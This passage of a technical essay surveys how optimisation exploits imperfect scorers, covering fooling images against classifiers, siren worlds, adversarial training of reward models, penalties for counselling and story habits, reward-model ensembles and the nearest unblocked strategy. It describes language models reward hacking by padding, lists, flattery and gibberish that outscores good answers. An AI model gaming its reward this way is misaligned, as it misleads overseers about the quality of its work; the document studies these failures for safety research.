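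Searches that differ only in their random seed start with the same odds of producing each output, while a different starting policy changes those odds. Agreement between seeds is therefore weaker evidence that there is only one solution than agreement between searches with different starting policies.

### The dispute about faces

A 2022 dispute about generated faces depended on whether a system samples typical outputs or searches for the highest-scoring one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

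Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this example removes a whole component of value, while a trained system is more likely to make small errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, but image generators do not leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits looked blatantly wrong to her, although she once saw one made of green goo.

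Grace's argument is strongest as a claim about learning. Someone drawing a face from memory can forget a feature, but a network trained on many photographs learns features that nobody thought to list. She suggests that if AI systems can learn human values as well as they have learned faces, their errors may be small enough to be harmless.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, answered that the relevant test is whether the most face-like image possible looks human. A system that plans using a learned measure of value will choose the plan that scores highest, and good performance on typical cases does not show that the highest-scoring case is good. One commenter made the same point about essays. Finding an excellent essay takes more than the ability to produce typical ones, because the search also needs a measure of quality that remains reliable under heavy optimisation. AlexNet illustrates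 the problem because it confidently classifies unrecognisable patterns.

Other commenters objected that image generators do not maximise a face score. The website used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from photographs. After training, the website drew random numbers and displayed the resulting image. One commenter set the numbers to their most probable values and got an ordinary face. Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, can steer towards a description while staying close to realistic pictures. These commenters suggested that AI systems could plan in a similar way.

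These practices correspond to different values of β in the formula for π*. Grace's example has a very large β, at which the policy samples from π_ref. Soares describes β close to zero, where only the score matters. A guided diffusion model lies in between, and whether it produces exploits depends on how strong the guidance is.

A commenter siding with Soares accepted that staying close to realistic images works for faces, but argued that it works because good faces are typical. An excellent plan might be unlike anything in the training data. The formula gives an unusual good output the same penalty in nats as an equally unusual exploit, so a penalty strong enough to exclude the exploit may exclude the good output too. People can also judge a face at a glance, but may be unable to tell whether a complicated plan is good.

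Grace's evidence shows that networks can learn what faces look like, but it does not show that their scores stay reliable when maximised. A discriminator also keeps learning while the generator trains, so it is not a fixed scorer. One commenter predicted that the generator would start to produce strange images if the discriminator stopped learning, but had not tested this. However, maximising a score does not always produce nonsense, as the volcanoes from Fort and Whitaker's layered search show.

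### Siren worlds

Armstrong (2014) had already argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that a stronger search can make the result worse. He imagines people searching through possible future worlds for the one that looks best. A *siren world* is a terrible world that an AI system has designed to look attractive. A *marketing world* is also bad but looks attractive, though no one designed it to deceive. He concludes that constrained or imperfect searches are safer than an unlimited one.

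His argument depends on the share of bad worlds growing as the threshold rises. Suppose there are 1,000 good worlds that score at least 80 for attractiveness and ten marketing worlds that score above 98. With a threshold of 80, about 1% of the worlds that pass are bad. If only two of the good worlds score above 97, raising the threshold to 97 leaves twelve worlds, ten of them bad.

Marketing worlds can score higher than good worlds because they don't have to satisfy wants that the score leaves out. Satisfying those wants may lower a good world's score. Without this trade-off, the highest-scoring world might also be the best one.

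One commenter objected that lowering the threshold does not by itself improve anything the score leaves out. A random world that passes is likely to be good only if most passing worlds are good. For instance, a moderate threshold would not have helped with the network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, because most images were unrecognisable even when they scored the same as real digits.

A weaker search is therefore safer only if it draws its candidates from a source that mostly produces good ones, such as a decent reference policy.

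## What happens when exploits are patched or scorers are combined

Repairing a scorer is one way to find out how many separate faults it had. One repair should remove most of the exploits if they share a cause, and leave most of them working if they don't.

The next search's score is only a coarse test of this. Gradient ascent against the twenty-direction scorer would keep reaching 10 until the twentieth correction.

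### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues repaired their classifiers by adding a category for fooling images. They filled it with images evolved against the existing network, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then evolved images against the new network. All the evolved images came from the pattern-generating encoding.

For handwritten digits, they added 6,000 images in the first round and 1,000 in each later round, producing 15 networks, counting the original. By the end, the extra category made up about a quarter of the training images. The evolved images reached a median confidence of 99.99% on the original network and 99.15% on the fifteenth. The median dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was above 97% again for the fifth and eighth.

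The networks did learn to recognise images from earlier rounds of evolution. The fifteenth network misclassified about 97 of 12,300 validation images (0.79%). About 95 of those errors were among the 10,000 digits (0.95%), which leaves about two among the 2,300 evolved images. Half of the evolved images came from the start of a run, so not all of them had fooled a network. The repair therefore worked on images outside the training set, but evolution still found new images that fooled the networks.

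This result may reflect many separate exploits, but it has two other possible explanations. Retraining could have created new faults, or the evolved images could have kept exploiting an old fault while changing just enough to avoid the extra category. Scoring each round's images on the original network would help distinguish these explanations, because images that exploit a fault created by retraining should score poorly there.

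The same repair worked much better on ImageNet. After one round, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers had put 9,000 images in the extra category, about seven times as many as in a normal one. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling, though a similar imbalance did not help with digits.

The researchers then showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, which use the same encoding but were unlike the images in its training set. The network put 45 of them in the extra category, apparently because it had learned a feature common to pattern-generated images. A classifier's confidences add up to 100%, so when the network assigns most of its confidence for an image with that feature to the extra category, little is left for "starfish".

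One repair can therefore remove many exploits even if they don't share a cause. The network may still respond to the orange of a starfish and the stitching of a baseball for unrelated reasons. The fooling images share a style, which the extra category detects. It also catches good outputs in the same style, such as the PicBreeder pictures, which people could recognise. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the digit networks did worse because pattern-generated images are harder to tell from digits than from photographs.

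The ImageNet result does not show that the network resists other searches, because the researchers retested it only with the pattern-generating encoding. A network that has learned to reject regular patterns might still accept the static that the direct encoding produces and the third kind of image that gradient ascent produces. A longer search with the pattern-generating encoding might also succeed, as a longer search with the direct encoding did against the original AlexNet.

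### Using disagreement to find exploits

Nguyen and colleagues could label every evolved image as a fooling image without checking it. For a reward model, somebody has to work out which high-scoring responses are bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between two reward models to do this automatically.

Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model. The attacker tries to write responses that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores low. Both models' scores are first put on the same scale. If a response y beats the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

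R₁(y) − λR₂(y).

Otherwise the reward is much lower. The researchers chose λ from values between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ matters far more than a very high one from R₁. If the two counted equally, the attacker might just find good responses that R₁ overrates. In a test that used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

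Small disagreements between the two models were uninformative. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05, so penalising every disagreement would mostly add noise. On the attacker's responses, where the two models disagreed strongly, the correlation was −0.70.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and paired the attacker's responses with ordinary ones. Human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. The exploits differed between models. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

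Few of these attacks worked on the other reward models. This suggests that each model has its own faults, but the search also made such a result more likely. In the attack on Nemotron 340B, for example, R₂ was Llama-Nemotron 70B, another of the three targets, so the attacker was looking for responses that would fail on that model. It would have received little reward for an exploit that worked on both.

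The researchers repaired smaller reward models of their own. They paired each exploit with a better response from the starting model, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the procedure tripled the computation required.

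Two rounds is far fewer than the digit networks went through without success. However, the result shows only that this attack stopped finding exploits, just as an estimate of unseen families applies only to the search that produced the sample. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an exploit if all the reward models overrate it. They also found that adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, and suggest that the examples were too similar.

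Zhang and colleagues later searched among texts that Adv-RM's attacker would be unlikely to generate. They swapped tokens, used no second reward model, and found the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. They describe Adv-RM as limited to readable language, which is mostly right, although it did find the nonsense in the middle of long texts. Their results show that reward models can have exploits that Adv-RM is unlikely to find. They don't show that Adv-RM's repair fails, because the newer Skywork models they attacked had not gone through it.

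Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on the gibberish as future work. If the ImageNet result is a guide, a reward model might fairly easily learn to reject gibberish as a style, but this training would not make it less vulnerable to flattery.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and change the total score during training. A judge checks each response against a list of active penalties, and the total score is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty the response triggers. They remove a penalty from the list once no response in a batch triggers it.

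The table compares this method, which added 20 counselling penalties and 15 story penalties, with training on the reward model alone. Quality is the score on a separate benchmark, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The last two columns are averages over the final 50 of 200 steps.

| Task | Training | Best quality | Quality at end | Reward model's score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
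| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the penalties improved the responses and lowered their reward model scores. We would expect this if much of the extra score had come from exploits. Counselling responses improved most on the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, which is close to what the penalties target, but they also improved on the other four criteria.

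The most common habits continued at a low rate despite the penalties, and the average counselling reply still had between one and two of the 20 habits, compared with more than four without penalties. New habits also kept appearing. The method added 11 counselling penalties in the first 100 steps and nine in the second 100, which is little sign of a slowdown, although the true slowdown may be larger because some of the later penalties overlap with earlier ones. For stories, it added 11 and then four.

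Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model permanently by making about 15,000 new preference pairs and adding them to the original 30,000 examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the 20 habits and the rejected reply had at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% versus 78.5%). When they trained a language model against it, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising.

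A search with penalties, run against the new reward model, found 15 habits that the researchers describe as mostly different from the original 20. Judging by their descriptions, though, at least six closely match old habits, such as asking several questions at once, restating what the patient said and offering a menu of options. Either the repair did not fully remove the reward model's preference for these habits, or the language model already tended to write that way. Scoring matched replies with and without each habit on both reward models would show which explanation is right.

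One of the new habits was ending a conversation with a single word or fragment. Many of the original habits made replies longer, so the new preference pairs may have made the reward model favour short replies too much, much like the overcorrection for length that Fein and colleagues found. A repair can therefore add an exploit as well as leave old ones in place.

### Requiring several scorers to agree

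Another approach is to use several scorers and hope that they have different faults. If an output has to pass every scorer's threshold, the high-scoring set is the overlap of the separate sets:

{x : f₁(x) ≥ t₁, f₂(x) ≥ t₂, …, f_K(x) ≥ t_K}.

Adding a scorer can only shrink the set of outputs that all the scorers rate highly. Good outputs that any one scorer underrates are excluded, while exploits that work on every scorer remain.

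Combining scorers with unrelated faults may not give much protection either, because one output can exploit several faults at once. Suppose two linear scorers respond to perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂. Adding 10w₁ + 10w₂ to an image raises both scores by 10 and takes a step of about 14 units, compared with 10 units for one scorer. For K such scorers the step is 10√K, so exploiting 25 scorers takes a step only five times as long as exploiting one. This fits the finding by Fort and colleagues that ensembles have lower-dimensional class regions, although the other methods they used to make networks more robust raised the dimension.

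Many systems average the scores instead of setting a separate threshold for each scorer. A very high score from one scorer can then make up for a low score from another. This effect is limited for classifiers because confidence cannot exceed 100%. For example, an average of 90% across three networks requires at least 70% from each. Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, so a high average does not guarantee that every score is high.

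Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks with different designs: AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, images for 231 of the 1,000 categories had an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median was 65.2%. Against AlexNet alone, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, so probably somewhat fewer than 500 categories reached 90%. Combining the networks may have roughly halved the number of categories that reached 90%, though the shorter search could account for part of that reduction.

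The search fooled the ensemble more often than the transfer tests might suggest. Only about a fifth of the images evolved for AlexNet or GoogLeNet kept their label on the other network. Those images evolved without any pressure to fool the other network, whereas a search against the ensemble can select for images that fool all three. The 231 successes might rely on features that all three networks learned, or they might combine a pattern that fools AlexNet with another that fools GoogLeNet. Deleting parts of the images and checking which network's confidence fell would help distinguish these explanations.

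### Ensembles of reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how the source of the differences between an ensemble's reward models affects how well the ensemble protects against exploits. Developers typically build a reward model by *pretraining* a language model on a large collection of text, then *fine-tuning* it on human preferences. For each of three model sizes, the researchers pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

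All 25 reward models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but they diverged when the researchers used them to choose between responses. Two models with different pretraining usually gave their highest scores to different responses among the same 16 candidates. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including in giving high scores to responses that the other models scored lower.

The researchers combined reward models into ensembles of five, some with members that shared the same pretraining and some with members that did not. In one test, they used each scorer to choose the highest-scoring of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare that summary with one from the starting model. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained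 separately. During reinforcement learning, reward hacking was clearest with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles.

How the scores were combined mattered less. The mean did about as well as the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree. Comparing scores across reward models needs care, because preference data only establish differences between responses to the same prompt. One model could add 100 to every score for a prompt and still predict the same preferences, but it would never give the lowest score in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models to keep the scores for each pair close to zero on average, which prevents this.

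Even ensembles with different pretraining had exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five:

- Answers from a chatbot increasingly took the form of lists.
- Summaries of online posts became about twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied about twice as much text from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data, but in about half of the answers after training against the ensemble. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone. An exploit can raise an averaged score without raising every member's score equally.

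The reward models had different pretraining seeds but the same design, and they learned from the same preference data, so a pattern in those data can mislead all of them. Ensembles gave little improvement on the factual accuracy task, where a response can easily avoid mistakes by leaving things out. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, so their agreement there is weak evidence that a response is good.

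A language model judge that had not been trained on the preference data found more hacking than the larger reward model did when it was the judge. The larger reward model had been trained on the same data as the ensemble and probably shared some of its errors.

Full ensembles take a lot of compute, and later work has looked for ones that take less. *UMM-RM* (2025) says in its overview that reward models that share a network and differ only in their final layer protect less well than ones that also have small trainable additions inside the network. This agrees with the pretraining results, where members that shared less also gave more protection.

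### When adding a scorer makes things worse

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four scorers to train an image generator. Two of them, ICT and HP, predicted people's preferences between images about 88% of the time. HPS was right 73% of the time, and CLIP, which mainly measures how well an image matches its prompt, was right 60% of the time.

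Training against CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% after 400 steps and lowered the HP score by 4.4%. Combining scorers is useful when they disagree like this, because a change that raises one score and lowers the other cannot easily do well on both. By comparison, an exploit for one linear scorer has no effect on the score from another that is orthogonal to the first.

The researchers compared each trained generator's images with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained generator's image scored better on all four scorers and how often it scored worse on all four. If each scorer's comparison were an independent coin toss, both figures would be about 6%.

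| Training target | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| All four, best weights tried | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

A weighted sum of all four scorers produced no more all-round improvements than HP alone, but it reduced all-round failures. With equal weights, the generator mostly raised the score that was easiest to raise, and its images beat the starting model's 83% of the time on HPS but only 47–52% of the time on the other three.

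The method that did best removes weak scorers during training when a vision-language model detects early signs of reward hacking, and continues with the strong ones. Dropping a weak scorer can help because, in a weighted sum, it can pull the optimiser towards its own faults. If every scorer had its own threshold instead, dropping one could only let more exploits through. Human judges preferred the method's images to those from the best-weighted sum about 80% of the time. Ba and colleagues also set separate targets for each prompt, based on 50 images from the starting model, which may explain part of the gain.

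### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" describes a general problem with patching. When developers block one harmful way of getting a high score, a strong optimiser is likely to switch to the most similar unblocked one, which may be harmful for much the same reasons.

Under a KL penalty, the next strategy is the remaining output with the highest value of r(y)/β + ln π_ref(y). As an example, we compare three invented exploits with one good answer at β = 0.1. Each exploit's net advantage is its gain in score divided by β, minus its drop in ln π_ref in nats, both relative to the good answer.

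| Exploit | Gain in score | Cost in nats | Net advantage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Padding | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Jargon | 0.4 | 7 | −3 |

Before any patch, the best policy writes the compliment about 3.3 million times as often as the good answer. A patch that takes 3 points off the compliment's score makes it very unlikely, but the policy then writes the padding about 8,100 times as often as the good answer. A second patch, for the padding, makes the good answer about 20 times as likely as the jargon, so no third patch is necessary.

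The number of repairs therefore depends on how many families have a positive net advantage. A scorer might have thousands of other exploits that training at this β would rarely produce. A stronger search can produce them. At β = 0.05, for example, the jargon has a net advantage of 1 nat and needs a patch. The next exploit may also be no less harmful than the last, because the optimiser ranks exploits by score and penalty, neither of which measures harm.

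The results from Baldo and colleagues partly fit this argument. New habits appeared as the penalties suppressed old ones, and a retrained reward model could still be exploited. But quality was better with the penalties than without them, so patching can be worthwhile even if it never removes every exploit.

The main reply to the argument is that a repair can cover exploits that nobody has found yet. The retrained ImageNet network rejected pictures unlike any it had been trained on, and two rounds of Adv-RM stopped the attack that produced its examples. The number of examples does not explain why only some repairs generalised. Adv-RM used about 1,000 pairs, while the less successful repairs used 15,000 counselling pairs and up to 19,000 digit images.

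A more plausible explanation is that a repair generalises when the exploits share a feature that good outputs lack. Regular patterns, for example, are easy to tell from photographs. Asking two questions in one reply is harder to patch, because good counsellors sometimes do it and the fault is doing it too often. If so, the strangest exploits may be the easiest to remove in bulk, even when they score highest. This remains a conjecture because the experiments used different scorers, searches and measures of success.

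### What multiplicity implies for robustness

A scorer with many dissimilar exploits may still be repairable. The exploits may all come from one fault, like the noisy images that exploit the linear scorer, or share a style that a single repair can detect. A scorer may also be far from safe when only one exploit has been found, because one is enough for an optimiser and others may appear after the repair.

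If a scorer had only one fault, an attack that succeeded before a repair and failed after it would be good evidence that the fault was gone. When a scorer has many faults, the failure is less reassuring because the same attack may be unable to reach the others. Retesting with a different encoding, starting model or method is then more informative than repeating the old attack.

When scorers are combined, whether one exploit can score highly on all of them matters more than the total number of exploits. Two scorers could each have a thousand exploit families and still work well together if every output that exploits one gets a low score from the other. Combining two scorers would give no extra protection if each had only one fault and it was the same fault.
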